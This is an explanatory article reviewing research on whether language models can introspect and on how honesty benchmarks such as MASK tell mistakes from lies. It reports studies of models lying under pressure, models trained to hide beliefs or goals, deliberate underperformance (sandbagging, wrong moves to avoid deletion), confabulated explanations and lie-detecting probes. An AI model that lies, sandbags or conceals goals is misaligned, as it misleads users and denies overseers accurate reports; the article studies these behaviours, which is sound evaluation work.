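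Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the correct report. They contrast this with Gemini's claim, after writing a poem about elephants, that it had read its draft aloud several times. That claim has no connection to anything the model did and most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

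Song and colleagues tested what such temperature reports depend on by asking four GPT and Gemini models for "factual", "crazy" or neutral sentences at 21 temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, each model judged its own temperature and the temperatures of other models, given those models' prompts and sentences. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged the others', and neither kind of judgment beat chance.

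Comșa and Shanahan claimed only that a correct report can have the proper causal history, not that such reports are usually right. But the chance-level scores make even that claim doubtful, since a report that follows the word "crazy" in the prompt will sometimes be correct by coincidence. The scores are less informative about privileged access in general, because temperature is an awkward test of it. The system applies the temperature after the last layer, so it affects the model only through the tokens that end up in the context. In principle, the model could still infer the temperature privately by comparing each token with the probability it had assigned to it. Many improbable tokens would point to a high temperature, but these models showed no sign of making this comparison.

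### Predicting one's own answers

The best behavioural evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u". It had to answer at once, without writing "Fuji" first.

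Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without training for the task, so Binder and colleagues trained them on about 30,000 examples of it. They then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted the first model's responses to new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000.

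The models' predictions also roughly matched how often they would give less likely answers, even though their training examples contained only their most likely answer. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

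In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the likely answer in its middle layers and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the ability is limited to short answers. Even after training, the models predicted the length of a response, the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review no better than if they had always guessed the most common outcome. It would also make the ability less like looking inward than it first appears, because the model would be doing the task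 and describing the result.

The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful, in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5%.

### Grammar judgments and probabilities

A model might predict itself better than another model does because similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this similarity. They compared 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting values.

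The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives them:

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better English and compute a second preference, M, from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. If model A has access to its own probabilities, A's M should match A's D better than it matches the D of a very similar model, B.

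Song and colleagues analysed the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to make a comparison worthwhile. More similar models matched each other better, but after allowing for similarity, a model matched itself no better than it matched other models. Four sets of word-prediction questions, one made of random word sequences, gave the same result. The models' grammar judgments were well above chance, so they had understood the questions.

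The comparison with near-twins is weakened by how similar they are. If two models assign almost the same probabilities, even a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would match its twin's nearly as well. The low correlations are stronger evidence. On the grammar pairs, the correlation between M and D never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, so what a model says about a sentence accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in the probabilities it uses when writing.

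Song and colleagues suspect that similarity between models also explains part of the result in *Looking Inward*, where the second model came from a different family. Similarity less easily explains why GPT-4o's predictions adjusted to its changed behaviour. But training changes the weights that produce both the answers and the predictions, so the two could shift together without one depending on the other. The studies also differ in that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while the grammar study did not.

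### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided the problem of similarity by changing a model's hidden states and checking whether its reports changed too. To get a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the hidden state when the model was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model read the question and answered.

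An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the models tested, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so an observer who read only the prompt could not have told the trials apart. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not just make the model say yes. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no" did not make it say yes more often. Random vectors led to detections in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much larger.

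But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the answer suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials. Successful reports also included details the experiment couldn't verify. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as something like a light switched on in a dark room. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

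### Words placed in a model's mouth

In a technique called prefilling, a developer writes the beginning of a model's answer and lets the model continue. Lindsey used it to test whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else inserted. The prompt gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident.

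The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" did not fit. To find out whether it also used its earlier hidden states, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the sentence before the inserted word. Opus 4.1 was then less likely to deny choosing the word, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the vector for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the inserted word.

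So the model's answer depended partly on whether its earlier hidden states had pointed towards the word. This is useful evidence that the answer was grounded in those states, but a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about what that state means. In the manipulated trials, this dependence led the model to claim as its own a word that Lindsey had written.

### Detecting a change, or only something odd

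Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these and similar experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Reading hidden states is not enough, because a model does that in every task, including ones nobody calls introspection, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

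One of the experiments Singh and colleagues challenge is by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team had a model read sentences about everyday conduct and computed a label for each sentence from the model's hidden states. They then showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Llama models did well. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict many of these labels just as well from the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. When they defined the labels by an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. A model could therefore do the original task by reading the sentences, without monitoring its hidden states.

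Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, closed the same loophole when testing whether models can control their hidden states. They told four open models to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns. The score came from a probe on the hidden states, and the models did not know what it measured. Because the text was fixed, a model could raise the score only by changing its hidden states. The effects were small and varied across models and datasets. Lindsey had found that Claude models represent aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying an unrelated sentence, but in that experiment the prompt named the concept.

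Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the condition of privileged access. But they object that on Lindsey's trials "my hidden states were altered" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct answer does not show which of them the model detected. They added trials in which only the prompt was unusual, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the question offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

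Part of this result may come from the wording. If the only choices are an injected thought and no disturbance, a model just told to be obsessed with something could reasonably choose the injected thought. The wording explains the failure with three choices less well. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success at detecting injections does not prove introspection, not that models lack it. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

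*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) questions another part of the result. Singh and colleagues summarise it as arguing that models can detect that something was injected but cannot identify the concept. If so, a model's report that there is an injected thought deserves more trust than its report of what the thought is about.

### The parts of a model that produce a report

Two later studies looked for the mechanisms behind such reports. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the open-ended question with one that needs no grader. A prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They read its answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model cannot get clues from its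 own writing.

The table gives averages over six sets of labels, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Correct (%) | Concept injected | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 (44–65) | 89 (73–97) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 (27–72) | 63 (13–97) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 (39–84) | 88 (50–100) |

These figures are favourable because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The wide ranges also show how much the reports depend on incidental details, such as whether the labels are letters or shuffled digits. Still, the models were not just reacting to a word or to any large disturbance. They rarely located the concept when the researchers wrote it into the text as one of the ten tokens, and they performed below chance with random vectors of the same size.

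Two groups of attention heads accounted for much of the model's ability to report where an injection was. 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to their values without an injection suppressed the report, even though the router heads still encoded the location.

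Zou and colleagues answer the objection about oddness by disputing its definition of introspection. They count detecting an internally caused change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the model reaches its answer by an internal route, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Their results support the first two conditions, but don't settle whether the model represents its state as altered or only responds to the change, which is the question Singh and colleagues want answered.

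Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau studied preferences instead of injected concepts in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with their own weights for five attributes of a product. For example, if a character has a weight of −2 for noise and −1 for price, a washing machine with a noise level of 0.2 and a price of 0.9 scores −1.3, and one with a noise level of 0.7 and a price of 0.1 scores −1.5, so the model should choose the first. The model was trained only on such choices, and the training data didn't include the weights.

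Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answer with the weights its choices implied. Early in training, the choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. The model had never trained on describing its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their descriptions did not become accurate.

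Whether a model reports its preferences accurately seems to depend on where it stores them. In models with accurate reports, the region around layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In models with inaccurate reports, choices depended most on layer 49, while reports still depended most on layer 38. Across 32 matched pairs of models, the similarity between the parts used for the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 14B, which does not normally learn to report its preferences, training only the first 10 to 20 layers made its reports much more accurate.

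This gives researchers a sign of grounding that they can use without understanding the report. But it comes from a narrow case, in which the "self" is a character the model plays and the training data ensure that a simple set of weights describes that character correctly. A difference between group averages also doesn't mean that the method could reliably judge a single model.

### Questions that change the state

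Asking about an internal state can also interfere with measuring it. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models. These names refer to directions in the hidden states that shift the tone of a model's writing, and the study doesn't show that the models feel anything. In 100 ten-turn conversations per model, they asked the model after each turn to rate the state from 0 to 9, and read the probe before and after the question.

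The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading at the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as much. Where the ratings were positively and significantly related to the probe, its reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when taken before the question and 13.6% when taken after it.

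Pushing the hidden states along these directions changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the ratings do depend on them to some extent. But a rating was most strongly related to the probe for the state it was supposed to measure in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model.

Attention can still reach the hidden states from before the question, but the weak relationship suggests that these models rarely use them when they answer. A researcher who compares a rating only with the hidden state at the moment of answering would overestimate how well the rating describes the earlier conversation. Neither problem became smaller in larger models, up to the largest at 27 billion parameters.

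### Training a model to report internal facts

Ordinary training never shows a model its own hidden states. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tried adding training that does. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. Geiping prefers the term to "introspection" because others can check where a limb is, just as they can check the internal facts in these experiments.

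Many current models divide some of their layers into small networks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each such layer. You can't tell from the text which experts a token went to, but the software can record it. Geiping trained models to answer questions like these about a token in the conversation, in this case "cat".

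| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for "cat"? | An expert's number |
| How much of the routing weight at layer 17 went to the leading expert? | A percentage |
| Which token was the third most likely to follow "cat"? | A token |
| What probability did you give the token that actually followed? | A percentage |

A trained report must meet three conditions to count as proprioception. An observer with full access to the model must be able to verify the state, the generated text must not show it directly, and the report must change when the state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. Geiping also argues that the correct answers used in training should come from the current model. Training changes the weights and therefore the routing, so a model that learns from old records can do well only by guessing from the text.

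The models learned to give such reports quickly and to generalise them, without losing other abilities. This shows that models can report some internal facts once they are trained to. Lindsey's finding is different, because Claude had no training in detecting injections. Beating the chance rate of 1 in 256 is also weak evidence of privileged access, because routing depends partly on the token. A second model trained on the same records could learn which experts usually handle which words, so a model with privileged access would have to report its own routing more accurately than that second model could predict it.

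*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also trains models to report low-level internal signals. It leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access and proposes a comparison of this kind, in which a separate model learns to predict the first one's answers.

### Miscounted letters and introspection

A model's failure to count the r's in "strawberry" doesn't show that it can't describe its own hidden states. The number of r's is a fact about the input, and it is the same for every model and every tokenizer. An outside observer can find it by counting, so privileged access to the model's own states would add nothing.

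Using Geiping's third condition, we can tell the two kinds of question apart by checking whether the correct answer could change while the text stays the same. The answer to "Which number was most probable just before you answered?" could change, because another model, or the same model after more training, might have given a different number the highest probability, whereas the answer to "How many r's are in this word?" would stay the same. If the word has three r's and the model is about to answer "two", the correct answer to the question about probability is two, and the correct answer to the question about the word is three. A model could therefore miscount the letters and still describe its own state correctly, much as a person without glasses can misread a sign but accurately report that it looks blurred.

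The experiments contain something close to this combination. Zou and colleagues found that models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could report an injected concept's position at above-chance rates. Models of about the same size counted letters at chance level when they had to answer immediately. In the letter-counting tests, nobody asked the models to describe their hidden states, even where a probe could read the right count from those states.

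How a tokenizer splits "strawberry" differs from model to model, but anyone with a model's tokenizer can look up the answer. The model's own answer, right or wrong, is therefore not evidence about whether it can introspect or has privileged access to itself.

A model's trouble with letters can distort a test of introspection. Binder and colleagues asked models for the second character of the answer they would give, which required them to predict the answer and also spell it. GPT-3.5 was bad at this task and showed almost no advantage in predicting itself. Its failures could reflect poor self-prediction, poor spelling or both. Asking it separately for the second letter of a given word, such as "Fuji", would help distinguish these causes.

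### From one accurate report to another

A correct report of one internal state also doesn't show that a model will report others correctly. Lindsey found that recognising inserted words depended most on a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, while detecting injected concepts depended most on a layer about two thirds of the way through. Injection at the later layer did not affect the model's recognition of inserted words. The two abilities therefore seem to use different mechanisms, although both involve a model's access to its earlier states.

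Training on self-prediction also transferred very little to other tasks. After Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o this training, its overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset rose only from 47% to 48%, while a control model trained on similar exercises without the questions about itself reached 49%. GPT-4o's score for predicting its own next tokens rose more, from 26% to 41%, but that task, unlike the others, closely resembles what the model had practised.

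Accuracy can vary within a single answer. Opus 4.1 could correctly name an injected concept and then describe how it felt in terms nobody can check. The correct name makes the description more convincing, but the experiment gives no reason to think the name and the description come from the same source.

Some transfer occurs. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* finds a moderate overlap between the parts of a model used to report injected signals and those used to report natural ones, so learning about one may improve reports of the other. Researchers could measure how far this transfer goes by training one of Geiping's models to report its routing and then, without further training, asking it about a different kind of internal state, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They could check the reply by removing the hint's effect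 from the hidden states, and compare the reply with the guess of a second model that had read the same conversation.

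## Honesty evaluations: telling a mistake from a lie

A test of honesty has to measure what the model believes. If the test only counts correct answers, a model will appear more honest as it learns more facts, and a model that miscounts letters will appear to be lying.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. It measures accuracy by the belief, not the statement, and counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief and the model intends the listener to accept it. For the number of r's in "strawberry", this gives four combinations.

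| Belief | Statement | Is the belief accurate? | Is the statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | "Three" | Yes | Yes |
| Two | "Two" | No | Yes |
| Three | "Two" | Yes | No |
| Two | "Three" | No | No |

In the last row, the model tries to lie and tells the truth by accident.

MASK contains 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. A typical item has three steps:

1. Neutral prompts ask about the fact three times. If it is a yes-or-no fact, two related questions check whether the answers fit together. A model whose answers conflict counts as having no belief.
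2. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by making it the spokesperson of a politician accused of fraud.
3. A second language model, the judge, reduces each answer to a plain claim, and a program compares the claims.

Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but they did not measure the intention to mislead separately. On 150 examples, their automatic labels agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time.

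The results show that models with similar accuracy can lie at very different rates. GPT-4o's beliefs were accurate on 78.6% of the items, but it lied on 44.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly more accurate, at 82.2%, and lied on 26.6%. Later models do better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, which reports results on the 500 private items, gives Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score of 95.3%, compared with 82.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with reasoning.

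The honesty score is the share of items on which the model does not lie, so a model with no clear belief can also score well. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of the items, which gives it a better score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gave an explicitly honest answer on just 13.9%. On the rest, it evaded the question or had no stable belief. Scoring this way avoids counting confused models as liars. A model that answers "two" on one attempt and "three" on the next has no stable belief to contradict, and a model that always answers "two" is consistent with its belief even if the answer is wrong, so neither counts as lying.

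The protection fails if the neutral and pressured prompts differ in something other than pressure. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, includes a sample item with this problem. Under the neutral prompt, the model is supposed to reason before it answers yes or no, but under the pressure prompt it must answer with only yes or no. This hardly matters for a question about a well-known news event. But GPT-4o counts letters better when it reasons first. If an item in these two formats asked for a letter count, GPT-4o could answer "three" to the neutral prompt and "two" under pressure, and MASK would record a lie even if the pressure had no effect.

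### Facts supplied in the prompt

About 27% of MASK's items (274 in the public set) have no neutral questions to check what the model believes, because the system prompt privately gives it the relevant facts. The prompt also encourages the model to tell the user a different story. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes MASK's original code as comparing the pressured answer with either the model's neutral answer or the ground truth. An item with supplied facts takes two model calls at the default settings, compared with twelve for an item about a well-known fact, according to the formula in Inspect Evals' *Appendix*.

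MASK therefore assumes that the model has read the supplied facts correctly and accepts them. Inspect Evals also leaves these items out of the accuracy score, where a misreading would otherwise show up.

It is reasonable to assume that the model can read most of the facts in such prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines an item in which the model plays a secret service agent. After an incident at the facility the agent guards, the President asks whether the documents there are secure. A current model is unlikely to overlook the incident. But a model could more easily misjudge a text's length. Suppose the prompt contained a 620-word press release and the user asked whether it kept to a 500-word limit. A model that estimated the length at 480 words would say yes, which contradicts the text in its context but not its belief.

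It is less clear whether the model accepts the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the President in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured him that all was well. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. It may have been playing a role, like an actor who says something false on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

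Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) state the assumption as a rule in *Telling FIBS*. They count a model as believing a fact if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it. Whether the rule applies to a tokenization error depends on what counts as clear evidence. A tool result that reads "3 r's" qualifies, but the word "strawberry" alone does not, because the model still has to work out its letters.

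### Labels that change on a second look

Even a carefully matched comparison will mistake some honest answers for lies, because models choose their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model answers "three" 80% of the time and "two" 20% of the time, with or without pressure. The chance that three neutral answers are all "three" is 0.8³, or 51%, and the answer under pressure will contradict them 20% of the time. Including the rare case where all three neutral answers are "two", the test would find a lie in about 11% of attempts. Ren and colleagues also use a stricter measure that repeats the pressure prompt ten times and counts a single contradiction as a lie. The same model would be wrongly classified as lying 46.5% of the time on this measure. GPT-4o's measured rate of lying rose from 44.5% to 63.0% under the stricter measure. The increase may include both real lies that a single attempt missed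 and random variation.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues faced this problem in Anthropic's 2026 study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to provoke lies. They first identified possible lies by looking for contradictions between neutral and pressured answers. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidates using the correct answers and other background information, and changed about 25% of the labels.

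The changes were concentrated in sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Adding the user's opinion to a prompt sometimes changed the answer at random, towards that opinion or away from it. The first labels counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. In a related test of whether a model judges a statement differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

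A changed label may still be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with a human annotator, but the comparison used at most ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten for sycophancy, eight for factual lies from MASK, and seven for false explanations of the model's own reasoning. Its instructions are also ambiguous about miscounts. They define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the known correct answer, whatever the intention, but they also exclude honest mistakes, so "two r's" fits both descriptions. The labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are clearer on this point. They exclude misreadings and miscalculations unless there is evidence that the model misled deliberately, and a contradiction alone is not enough.

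One example from the Anthropic study shows how a lack of ability can look like a lie. The model sees a chess position as text and must choose which of two moves leads to mate. In one version of the prompt, it is given the role of a strong chess program and chooses correctly. In the other, it faces deletion if its rating gets too high, and it chooses the wrong move. A model that can't read the board and guesses both times would produce this pattern in a quarter of cases. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence of lying, although guessing is unlikely to explain why every model appeared to lie in more than 76% of the scenarios about hidden ability.

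### When the output and the probe disagree

Researchers have also tried to find out what a model believes by reading its hidden states. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes trained to recognise correct answers. Asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while the probe gives it 0.1. Some researchers had described such cases as lying. Liu and colleagues sorted these disagreements by how confident the output and the probe were, counting a probability above two thirds or below one third as confident.

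| | Output confidently wrong | Output unsure | Output confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | Confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

Most disagreements between the model's output and the probe fell into two categories. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer although the probe finds no clear answer in its hidden states. In heterogeneity, the output and the probe are accurate on different questions. Only one of the three datasets, a collection of true and false claims, had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. GPT-J's outputs on those claims were right 50.4% of the time, which is chance level, so the model may not have handled the question format at all. Liu and colleagues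 put "deception" in quotation marks because they consider a confident contradiction necessary but not sufficient for a lie.

A wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie just because a probe can read the right one from the model's hidden states. By that test, the small Qwen model that answers "1" to nearly every letter-counting question would often be classified as deceptive. But it would also answer "1" for a different word, so the answer has little to do with concealing this particular count.

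Later researchers trained probes on examples of lying, to detect lies directly instead of one particular fact. Testing these probes requires models that definitely lie, which are hard to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to repeat the sentence automatically.

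Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the belief they hide. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Detectors that read hidden states or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie.

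Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and more varied training examples. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal in the same words, but one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hidden states can therefore help to distinguish a lie from an honest statement even when the text is identical.

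A probe may still fail in a new setting. The research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, and each probe gave honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies on at least one dataset. Anthropic found that a prompt alone can make standard truth probes classify a false claim as true.

### One answer, four rules

Suppose a model answers "two" when a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry". We could judge the answer by whether it is true, matches what the model says under a neutral prompt, matches the output of a probe for the count, or is given again when the model is asked a second time. The table shows the result of each test in four imagined cases.

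| What happened | Truth | Neutral answer | Probe | Asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the wrong spelling | False | Honest: it always says "two" | Honest: the probe reads two | Honest: it repeats "two" |
| The hidden states contain the right count, but the model doesn't use it | False | Honest: it always says "two" | Lie: the probe reads three | Honest: it repeats "two" |
| The model usually gets it right but slips on this attempt | False | Lie: it said "three" | Lie: the probe reads three | Mistake: it corrects itself |
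| The model knows the count but has a reason to hide it | False | Lie: it said "three" | Lie: the probe reads three | Honest: it insists on "two" |

Only the last case is a lie. The answer is false in all four cases, so the truth rule can't distinguish the lie from the others. The neutral answer leads to the wrong verdict on the slip, and the probe leads to the wrong verdict on both the slip and the unused count. The model's own verdict is wrong only on the lie, which is the most important case.

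Experiments by Datta and colleagues suggest that the second case is realistic, and it may even be the case where a probe looks most convincing. Venkatesh compared lists of one repeated word with lists of different words. The model miscounted the repeated words, even though its middle and later layers encoded the count more precisely for those lists. Under a rule based on the probe, the clearest reading would count as the strongest evidence of a lie.

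The fourth rule depends on how the question is worded. "Are you sure?" prompts the model to count again, and if it now spells the word out, its new answer is based on letters it did not have in view before. "Did you lie?" asks about the earlier answer. After a prompt designed to take GPT-4o out of its role, its replies to such a question agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. Hopkins and colleagues found that this ability depends strongly on the model, measuring it by the chance that a lie gets a higher score than an honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording, and smaller models were close to guessing. All of them did better when asked about another AI's answer.

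A model may also be unable to say why it answered as it did. In one setting used by Hopkins and colleagues, a star marks the correct option in each worked example but a wrong option in the real question. The model picks the starred option and justifies it with an argument about the subject. Hopkins and colleagues label this a lie, but they suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. If so, the model is making up a plausible reason, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying a 1. It would then be sincere in answering "no" to "Did you lie?"

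None of the four rules tests for intent to mislead. In an example from EleutherAI, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, then that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The last statement contradicts the model's belief, but the reader has already seen the correct answer and the warning.

### Does training on such answers make a model dishonest?

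If contradicting a probe were the same as lying, we would expect training a model on such answers to make it less honest elsewhere. A 2026 experiment tested this with Qwen 2.5 32B. The model had to infer the gender of bloggers from 400 posts and commit to an answer, and it was wrong 29% of the time. The researchers trained some copies on the model's correct answers and others on false ones, then tested them on unrelated tasks.

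One of those tasks was a set of 90 questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) about topics that Chinese developers train their models to censor. Training changed the answers, but whether the training examples were true or false made almost no difference. Four of the trained copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model.

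The researchers then selected 34 answers that were persuasive but false. In 74% of them, a probe on the model's hidden states from before it began to reason recovered the blogger's real gender. Training on these answers made the model repeat the government's framing more often but had no effect on its MASK results.

This is some evidence that a gap between the information readable in a model's hidden states and its stated answer does not by itself teach the model to deceive. The evidence is limited because the probe was right for only about 25 of the 34 answers, and the researchers had trained it on the bloggers' real gender. Its results show that the posts left usable clues in the hidden states, but not that the model had inferred the bloggers' gender, so the answers may have been ordinary mistakes. Longer training, or a task that rewards the model for hiding information, could also have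 a different effect.

### The opposite mistake

An evaluator who has learned about tokenization might excuse too many false answers as mistakes. Censored models, for example, give false answers that look like ignorance. Qwen3 models usually state falsehoods about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information. Casademunt and colleagues elicited more of it by removing the chat format and letting the model continue a plain text. The models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

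MASK's protection for confused models would also keep censored models from being counted as lying. If a censored model gives the same falsehood in answer to all the neutral questions, MASK counts that falsehood as its belief. If one answer is correct and the others are false, the model counts as having no belief, so it can't lie. Training puts pressure on these models in every prompt, including the neutral ones that MASK treats as free of pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition allows for this by requiring the evaluator to remove any incentive that training is likely to have created.

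A model could also fail a perception test on purpose. One of the models Cooney and colleagues trained does badly at mathematics when the question is in English but performs normally in other languages. An evaluator who tested it only in English would conclude that it couldn't do the mathematics.

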